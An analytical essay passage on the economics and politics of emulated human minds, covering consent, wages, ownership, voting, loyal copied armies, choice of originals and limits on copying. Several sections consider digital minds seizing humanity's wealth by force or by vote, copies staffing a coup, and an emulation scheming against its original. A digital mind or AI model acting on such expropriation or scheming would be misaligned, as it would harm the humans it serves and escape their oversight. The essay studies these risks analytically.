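The original can refuse consent only before she is scanned. The first scans would destroy her brain, and even if later ones did not, her copies would go on working after she changed her mind. She also has to sell the scan before anyone knows what it is worth. An investor who scans 1,000 people in the hope of finding one Ana won't pay each of them what Ana's scan is worth. A royalty would suit her better than a fee, because the investor could offer more if he had to pay her family only when she turned out to be the best. But the contract would have to be enforceable for as long as the copies ran.

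The nearest existing law protects performers. California's AB 2602, which took effect in January 2025, followed an actors' strike, and Proskauer's *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing Digital Replicas of Performers* traces it partly to the AI terms in the strike's settlement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), New York expanded its own rules in 2024 as well. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a contract clause that allows a digital replica is unenforceable for new performances if three things are all true:

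1. The replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. The contract doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms, and the uses go beyond what the contract and the original recording would suggest.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires.

The protection is narrower than it looks because it applies only when all three conditions are met. Suppose Ana signed a contract that let an insurer use her scan for any purpose. A court could throw out that clause if she had signed alone, but the clause would stand if her lawyer had negotiated the licence and the commercial terms were clear. The law makes it harder to sign away a replica without realising it, but it doesn't limit how many copies are made, how long they run or how little they earn.

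California's digital replica law probably wouldn't cover emulations, because it concerns a person's voice or likeness. Fenwick's *California’s New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness* quotes its definition of a replica as a "computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation". An insurer using an emulation to check claims doesn't need the original person's face or voice. A companion bill described by Perkins Coie restricts replicas of dead celebrities. Their position is closer to that of an original whose brain the scan destroyed, but this bill also covers only voice and likeness.

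An actor's replica also has no opinion about its contract, whereas an emulated worker could object to hers. If lawmakers extended these rules to minds unchanged, Ana's signature would bind a billion people who all remembered signing. Their owner could argue that each of them had agreed. They could answer that nobody today may sell herself for life, and that copying the seller afterwards doesn't make the sale valid.

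### What the copies could withhold

If Ana's copies refused to work, the owner could delete them and restart from a copy saved before the trouble began. This would work if something on the job had caused the grievance. If Ana would object to the job under any circumstances, every restart would lead to the same strike, and the owner would have to let insurers hire Ben. The copies could therefore demand at most the 5 cents an hour that the owner makes from them. They could demand more if the owner had already paid for expensive training, because Ben would need the same training to replace them.

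Hanson argues that low wages would make slavery barely profitable, but that depends on how low they are. In a review, Bayesian Investor asked whether wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and thought Hanson hinted at 50. An owner who seized everything a billion copies earned above hardware cost would gain about $88 billion a year at 1 percent and $4.4 trillion at 50 percent. The larger figure overstates the incentive to enslave copies, because some of it would have to repay the cost of training.

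One reader of Overcoming Bias argued that if emulations earned only 0.1 percent more than subsistence, an owner who spent 0.1 percent of the cost of each slave on monitoring would gain nothing from owning slaves. Customers could also erase the slave owner's advantage by paying $101 for something made by free workers rather than $100 for the same thing made by slaves.

An investor could collect much the same money through debt, without owning anyone. Hanson describes a debt arrangement in which the worker has to repay a loan but mostly chooses her own job and home. Ana's copies would be much freer under this arrangement than under slavery, although a copy who earned 5 cents an hour above her hardware cost would need more than two years of continuous work to repay $1,000.

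### Humans as shareholders

Humans would own nearly everything at the start, including the companies that owned the computers and the files. Hanson and Caplan disagree about how long this would last.

In a passage that Bet On It quotes, Hanson's book compares humans to retirees. Humans own property, stocks and patents, but their share of total wealth shrinks because they choose worse investments than emulations and spend more of their income. Caplan expects humans to keep all the wealth, since "Humans own ems, ems own nothing." On Econlib he compared emulations to ordinary employees, who don't dominate the shareholders of their company.

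Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth. The emulations' wealth doubles every month, as the book assumes the whole economy would, while the humans' wealth grows only 1.8-fold because they spend more and invest worse. Humans would hold 72 percent after a year and 42 percent after two years, though by then they would be more than a million times richer than when they started. Caplan (2016) thinks the world economy will never grow fast enough to double every year, and slower growth would slow the change in shares.

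Caplan's version depends on a law that stops emulations from owning property, and on someone to enforce it. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan (2016), wrote that it was unclear what would stop emulations from starting a company and becoming wealthy before humans could react. Hanson, replying to another reader on Econlib, pointed out that shareholders have little control over public companies today. Managers who thought a thousand times faster than the owners would be even harder to supervise. Humans might therefore remain the economy's legal owners and receive its dividends for some time, with little say in what it did.

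Some emulations could become very rich. Hanson argues in *Future Wealth Inequity* that human fortunes are limited because people die, spend more as they get richer, and have children with different habits. An emulation could reinvest most of its wealth indefinitely. He compares the resulting inequality to that of firm sizes, which are more unequal than personal fortunes, and estimates that the richest individual might hold about 4 percent of the world's wealth, compared with 0.04 percent when he wrote. The copies of Ana who check claims would stay poor, while one patient copy who had bought computer companies early might own the machines the others run on.

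Individual humans could also fare very differently from the human average. A person who owned no shares or property would lose her wages and gain nothing from the growth, and the book says such people are likely to starve without charity or government help. Hanson notes that redistribution among humans would be unusually cheap, because most would already be retired and a tax couldn't discourage them from working.

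Humans wouldn't need a large share of resources to live well. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01 percent and digital minds the rest. They think the third option could be at least 90 percent as good for humans as having everything, because the total would be so large. They think it would be difficult to make such an arrangement last when the digital minds are more numerous and faster.

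### Half a percent per generation

Caplan tried to quantify that difficulty by supposing that each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's wealth. Because emulations live through millennia in one human year, he put the chance of expropriation at around 40 percent a year. His figure is consistent with about 100 generations a year, which would give a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.995^100) that at least one generation would seize the wealth.

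| Risk per generation | After 40 generations | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.005% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |

At a thousand times human speed, 100 generations a year means a new generation every ten years of the workers' experience. With a more usual 25 years, there would be 40 generations a year, and Caplan's 40 percent would fall to 18 percent. Hanson expects the whole era to last a year or two, so the last column roughly covers all of it, using Caplan's count of generations.

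The calculation also treats the risk in each generation as independent of the others. In an economy copied from a few hundred people, each generation would largely be the same people again. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the leading clans are inclined to rob humans, and that if they are, they have a 5 percent chance of doing so in any generation. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5 percent, but the cumulative risk after 100 generations is 10 percent instead of 39, because clans that aren't inclined to rob humans at the start don't become so later. Clans that are inclined to would almost certainly do so within 100 generations, so the choice of originals would matter more than the number of generations.

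Caplan expects emulations to develop a separate identity within a few generations and to feel less and less connected to humans who do no work and own most of the wealth. He thinks the risk to human control would therefore rise, but only if the emulations had ordinary human motives. He expects owners to choose docile ones who would leave humans in charge.

Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". His reason for hope is that emulations would rely on the same courts, contracts and financial markets as humans. If Ana's clan seized the humans' shares in a computer company, Ben's clan would wonder whether its own shares were safe, and lenders would stop trusting either clan. The clans would therefore have a reason to leave humans alone for as long as they needed one another's trust. Humans would have less protection if a few clans were strong enough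 not to need that trust, or if all the clans agreed that humans were a special case. Hanson recommends mixing human and emulation institutions, which would make that agreement harder to reach.

### Counting votes

Emulations could also take humans' wealth legally, by voting. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if each digital mind had a vote, digital minds would soon be an enormous majority and would control welfare payments and the rules of property.

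A clan could gain votes cheaply by making more copies of itself. Suppose a city has a billion emulated voters and Ana's clan makes up 16 percent of them, the share expected for the largest of 300 clans. Another 680 million copies would give the clan half the votes. Running them at human speed for the hour of the election would cost $680 million. Slower copies cost proportionally less, so running them at a thousandth of human speed would cost $680,000.

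A welfare payment would have the same weakness. If a city paid every resident $30 a day and a computer cost $24, each new copy would bring in more than she cost, and clans would keep copying until the money ran out.

Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and prefers to weight votes by speed. Running 680 million copies at a thousandth of human speed would then add only 680,000 votes. A clan's votes would therefore follow its spending on computers. The rule would require intrusive monitoring of everyone's speed. It would also leave humans with almost no say, because eight billion humans would have the same weight as eight million emulations running at a thousand times human speed.

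In *Ideas wanted*, a forum post, a writer from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how democracy could survive copying. One rule proposed in the replies was that a person who makes a copy should divide her vote with it, which would keep the total number of votes constant. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar suggestion. This rule would remove any reason to make copies for votes, but 300 originals and their copies would have only 300 votes between them, even if there were trillions of copies, so the humans who had never been scanned could outvote the whole workforce. Emulations with enough power to change the rule would surely try to do so.

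Another proposal was to make new copies wait for a vote, as children do. An eighteen-year wait would take less than a week if measured in an emulation's own time at the typical speed, but would outlast the whole era Hanson describes if measured in calendar years. A third reply objected that copies would vote as families even after their lives had diverged, and that a government that forced them to become different enough to vote differently might as well set the policy itself.

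Even with a fair rule for counting, alliances between clans would probably decide political outcomes. If 300 clans varied in size as firms do, the 13 largest would make up a bare majority of the workforce. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate firms and cities, and to use up a lot of resources through lobbying and constant policy changes.

Such coalitions shift because someone can nearly always make a better offer. Suppose three equal clans vote on how to divide $3 million. Ana's and Ben's clans agree to take $1.5 million each and leave Cara's with nothing. Cara's clan can then offer Ben's $2 million to change sides and still gain $1 million. Ana's clan can now make the same kind of offer to Cara's, and any division can be overturned in this way. Human parties face this problem too, but their members have family, friends and business on both sides. Members of a clan all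 share a reputation and an outlook, so the blocs would be harder to split, and nepotism would extend the same alliances to hiring and promotion.

Hanson suggests that some cities might avoid this by committing to decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each policy and the city adopts the one that bettors expect to do best. This would take many decisions away from the clans, but they would still have to agree on the city's goals.

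### An army from one saved state

A ruler today needs the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse an order. Shulman pointed out that a government of emulations could avoid this dependence. A single trusted emulation, saved at the right moment, could be copied to staff an entire army, police force and civil service with the same loyalties. Regularly resetting the copies to the saved version would keep those loyalties from drifting. There might even be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents.

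*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) makes the corresponding argument about AI workers. Fisher argues that citizens influence governments and companies partly by staffing them, and lose that influence once machines do the work. Fisher calls this protection "implicit guardrails". The argument applies whether engineers trained the worker or scanned her. A would-be dictator needs many workers who will obey, and copying means he only has to find or make one.

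If each officer had an even chance of obeying an order to arrest parliament, a coup that needed ten officers who decided independently would go ahead about once in a thousand attempts. If all ten were copies of one officer, it would go ahead half the time. An army drawn from ten clans would therefore be safer than one drawn from a single clan, as long as nobody could choose all ten clans for their obedience.

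A plotter could improve his odds by giving the order to copies of many candidates in simulations and recruiting one who obeyed. Candidates who suspected a simulation would have to guess who was testing their loyalty. An officer would refuse if she thought parliament was testing her, but obey if she thought it was the general.

The same uniformity could protect a constitution. Shulman lists enforcing a liberal democracy among its possible uses, along with banning weapons of mass destruction and maintaining permanent totalitarian rule. A parliament could staff its guard with copies of an officer who had refused every illegal order in thousands of trials. Whether the guard protected the constitution would depend on who chose the saved copy and whether anyone could later replace it without others noticing.

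Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more practical among emulations than among humans. A leader could run faster than everyone else and put short-lived copies of herself in the posts that require the most trust. She could also reassure wary citizens with a device he calls a safe. She and a sceptic each send a copy into a sealed computer, where the ruler's copy reveals her secrets. The sceptic's copy then sends out only a yes or no on whether the ruler is right. This could make a good ruler more trusted, though the sceptic would have to be sure that the ruler hadn't rigged the safe.

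The workforce Shulman describes could make war between states more likely. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, each able to destroy the other by striking first but certain to lose 90 percent of its own population in return. That prospect is terrible for people who want to stay alive, but a power whose members accept deletion as a routine part of their work would regard the loss as temporary, because it could use the spoils to rebuild its computers and restore the copies.

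He also describes how such powers might keep a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would watch for forbidden weapons on every side. Any member could raise the alarm independently, but limits on message length would keep inspectors from sending military secrets home in code. The powers would regularly reset the inspectors to their saved states, so they would forget what they had seen. A country could therefore admit its rival's inspectors without revealing its defences, provided it trusted the computers running them.

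## Choosing originals deliberately instead of by market

Employers who choose by output leave the originals' values and variety to chance. A government or laboratory could instead pick people on other grounds before any labour market exists, or let employers choose but limit the share of the workforce that one person's copies may fill.

### Benevolence as the test

Shulman expected superorganisms to fill the economy unless a world authority could restrain competition. Loyal copies could become that authority, so he thought humanity might do best to shape what they were loyal to. The people running the first project would select candidates for benevolence, test them as emulations and cultivate good character in them. These emulations would then form superorganisms and a world government closer to human values than those the market would produce.

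Under this plan, whoever scans first chooses the originals, and the chosen emulations enforce the choice. The tests would be cheap, but the plan needs a head start. A benevolent clan that gave up 5 percent of its output for its principles would lose its work to a clan that didn't, as Ben lost his to Ana, so it would have to take charge before rivals scanned their own candidates. A six-month lead would give emulations running at a thousand times human speed 500 years to think, but the first emulations might run at only five times human speed, which would give them two and a half years.

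In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) give the most detailed account of how to choose originals. They would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65 and make the tests tedious enough to put off less committed volunteers. The finalists would then live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford. They would reject people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence, and prefer people who care more about achievement, independence and everyone's welfare than about power and tradition.

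These criteria show why letting a trusted committee choose the originals is a problem. A preference for people who care little about tradition would count against many religious believers, although the same paper calls for originals from many cultures. The paper also favours donors who are "passive" and avoid conflict, which is close to the docility that Caplan expects slave owners to look for. Docile copies would obey a bad master as readily as a good one. Unlike employers, who mostly ignore values, a committee would impose its own on every copy.

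A parliament could reduce this power by setting the criteria in public, having a separate body run the tests, and drawing lots among everyone who passed. The lottery would stop officials from picking their friends, but whoever wrote the test would still decide who entered the draw.

### Running safety researchers faster

A narrower plan would copy a few researchers just to work out how to make advanced AI safe. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, describes the idea as running them faster instead of increasing their productivity. Feygin and colleagues also prefer to start with a team of AI safety researchers, scanned together so that no single emulation could go wrong unchecked.

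Whoever paid would probably choose the team, and the cost is very uncertain. One estimate in the discussion is that imaging one brain within ten years would take 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. Powerful X-ray machines might do it for $3 billion, but they may not distinguish the proteins that determine how each cell responds. Participants at a 2024 workshop guessed that a detailed human emulation would take ten years and cost $2–4 billion, but they did not agree on the figures (Rao 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that participants at another workshop rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, and also the least feasible.

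Choosing the team raises a conflict of interest, so Feygin and colleagues would bar the project's staff and their relatives. Colleagues might feel pressure to volunteer, and the staff couldn't stay objective about a friend. But safety researchers and emulation researchers already mix, and the sixty or so people at the 2024 workshop included both. A strict rule would therefore exclude many of the best candidates, though a looser one would let a small circle of acquaintances choose its own members to be copied.

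Dalrymple has reportedly said that the emulations might be unable to form new memories, which would rule out most research. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an emulation might scheme against its original if the original forced it to work constantly. A project that copied people for their trustworthiness would therefore have a practical reason to treat their emulations well.

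### What a volunteer agrees to

The reports on the 2023 and 2024 workshops don't discuss whom to scan or what volunteers should agree to. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) does list failed uploads, privacy breaches and mistreatment of conscious emulations as paramount concerns, and calls for standards for recognising sentience. In a talk summarised by Rao, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that successful emulations would start with human values, which leaves open whose values.

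Feygin and colleagues model consent on the Human Genome Project, whose donors couldn't withdraw their DNA sequences from the public database afterwards. They suggest asking close family for consent too, because a scan would expose far more than a DNA sequence, including what the volunteer knows about other people. The long stay with the researchers would give volunteers time to back out. Feygin and colleagues also ask whether it would be ethical to end an emulation that no longer saw the value of the project, but they leave the question open.

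People who believe that the emulation would be them have the most to lose. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, warns that your mind could be run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have your interests at heart, and that this is more worrying if the emulation really is you. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would still express enthusiasm. Its approval would therefore be weak evidence that the scan had turned out well for anybody.

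An alternative to choosing individual people to copy would be to average many brains. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an emulation called Emma, whose settings start as averages from thousands of eager volunteers. At first she is too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. The volunteers consented to their scans, but none of them could consent on Emma's behalf, because she isn't a copy of any of them. An economy filled with Emmas would have only one clan.

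### A public sample

A government could instead scan a broad sample of its citizens and keep the files. Going by the 2026 memo's figures, scanning 300 people over ten years would take 30,000 to 60,000 laboratory workers and about 480,000 microscopes, whose components would cost $30–60 billion. Hanson expects the era of emulated workers to last only a year or two, so the scanning would have to start long before emulated labour became cheap.

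At an early price of $20,000 an hour, running one copy of each of the 300 people would cost about $53 billion a year, but at $1 an hour it would cost $2.6 million. The government could therefore store the files and start the emulations later, as a gene bank stores semen from lost cattle lines. The sample could then represent moral views missing from the workers employers had copied, and supply new candidates for copying when a leading clan turned out to have a hidden weakness.

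A scan wouldn't get anyone a job, though. Most of these people would be far too slow to pay for their own computers, so their influence would depend on how much the public was willing to spend on running them. As long as scanning destroys the brain, a government couldn't fairly draft people for it and would have to rely on volunteers, who wouldn't be representative.

### Caps on copies and limits on shares

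A fixed cap on copies per original would soon become unworkable. If the cap were a million, a billion workers would need a thousand originals. But if the workforce doubled every month along with the economy, it would need about four million originals a year later. No plausible scanning programme could supply that many, so the cap would stop the country's economy from growing.

A limit on each clan's share of an occupation would allow it more posts as the economy grew. A competition authority could set the limit and audit employers, and rival clans would help enforce it because they could claim any post that another clan held illegally. The cost depends on how strict the limit is. The table is based on Hanson's assumptions about talent and the assumption that the best clans split the work equally.

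| Largest share a clan may hold | Clans needed | Output lost compared with using only the best clan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 25% | 4 | 4% |
| 10% | 10 | 7% |
| 1% | 100 | 14% |

Limiting each clan's share of government posts would reduce output less. If a tenth of the workforce worked for the government and no clan could hold more than a tenth of those posts, the country would lose about 0.7 percent of its output but gain protection against a coup by copies of one officer. The ruler would be most tempted to break this limit, so the clans would need their own access to the staff records. They would also need some say in which clans qualified, so that the ruler couldn't pick ten obedient ones.

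### The price of a diversity rule

If a law gave a tenth of all posts to copies of originals who are 20 percent less productive than the best, output would fall by 2 percent, to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 of what it was. In claims checking, if Ana's copies check 10 claims an hour and the others check 8, the average is 9.8 and a claim costs about 10.2 cents instead of 10.

By Hanson's figures, someone 20 percent less productive than the best is roughly the 300th-best person in the world at the job. A law spreading that tenth of the posts among 300 originals would therefore cost no more than this 2 percent. A government could get the same result by paying employers 20 cents an hour for each of the slower copies. The subsidy would be about $175 billion a year for a workforce of a billion, or 2 percent of the cost of the computers.

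If every insurer followed the rule, none would lose business to another. But a foreign insurer that used only Ana's copies would charge 10 cents a claim, and with wages at subsistence, there is little profit to give up to match that price. An import tax could protect the home market, but it wouldn't help exporters or restore the lost growth.

The lost growth matters more over time. Suppose two countries each double their economies every four weeks by reinvesting what remains after paying for power and replacing worn-out computers. One adopts the rule and loses 2 percent of its output. Its running costs stay the same, so the whole loss comes out of what it reinvests.

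| Share of output spent on running costs | Fall in the growth rate | Rival's size after one year | Rival's size after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1.2 times as large | 1.4 times |
| Half | 4% | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Nine-tenths | 20% | 6 times | 37 times |

Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, so the true figure is probably at least half. After two years, the country with the rule could be less than half its rival's size. To break even, the rule would have to bring benefits, such as fewer shared failures or better research, worth about 2 percent of output.

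### Holding rivals to the rule

Shulman thought that countries would drop such regulations, or fall under the influence of countries that had none. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that only a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop this kind of competitive pressure. A defensive advantage would let a country accept slower growth without fearing conquest, though its share of the world economy would still shrink.

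Hanson objects that a limit on copying would need strong global coordination and surveillance. This objection is weakest at the start, when emulations would be few, expensive and confined to a few laboratories. If each emulation needs at least 10,000 high-end chips, at roughly a kilowatt a chip, it will draw as much power as a small town. Anyone could hide the file, but the computers running it would be very hard to hide. A handful of governments could count the copies and agree on limits while little money was at stake.

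This advantage would disappear as computers got cheaper. If a computer cost $1 an hour, a small firm could run a thousand secret copies. That would matter little under a limit on each clan's share of the workforce, because a thousand copies are a millionth of a billion workers. To gain one extra percentage point, a clan would need ten million computers, at a cost of about $88 billion a year. The world Hanson forecasts would also be easier to inspect. Most emulations live in a few hot cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the space, and they want reliable records of who was copied from whom. Short-lived police copies could search private files and report only crimes.

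The hardest case is a government that hides its own copies, since it controls the police. Joint inspection teams of the kind Shulman proposed would help if states let them in, even if they took a few weeks to catch a cheat. With running costs at half of output, a country that secretly dropped the rule would be less than 3 percent ahead after four weeks. If the others found out by then, they could drop the rule too, and the cheat would have gained very little. A treaty could therefore survive on monthly inspections, provided each country believed the others would respond, although an actual response would end the rule everywhere.
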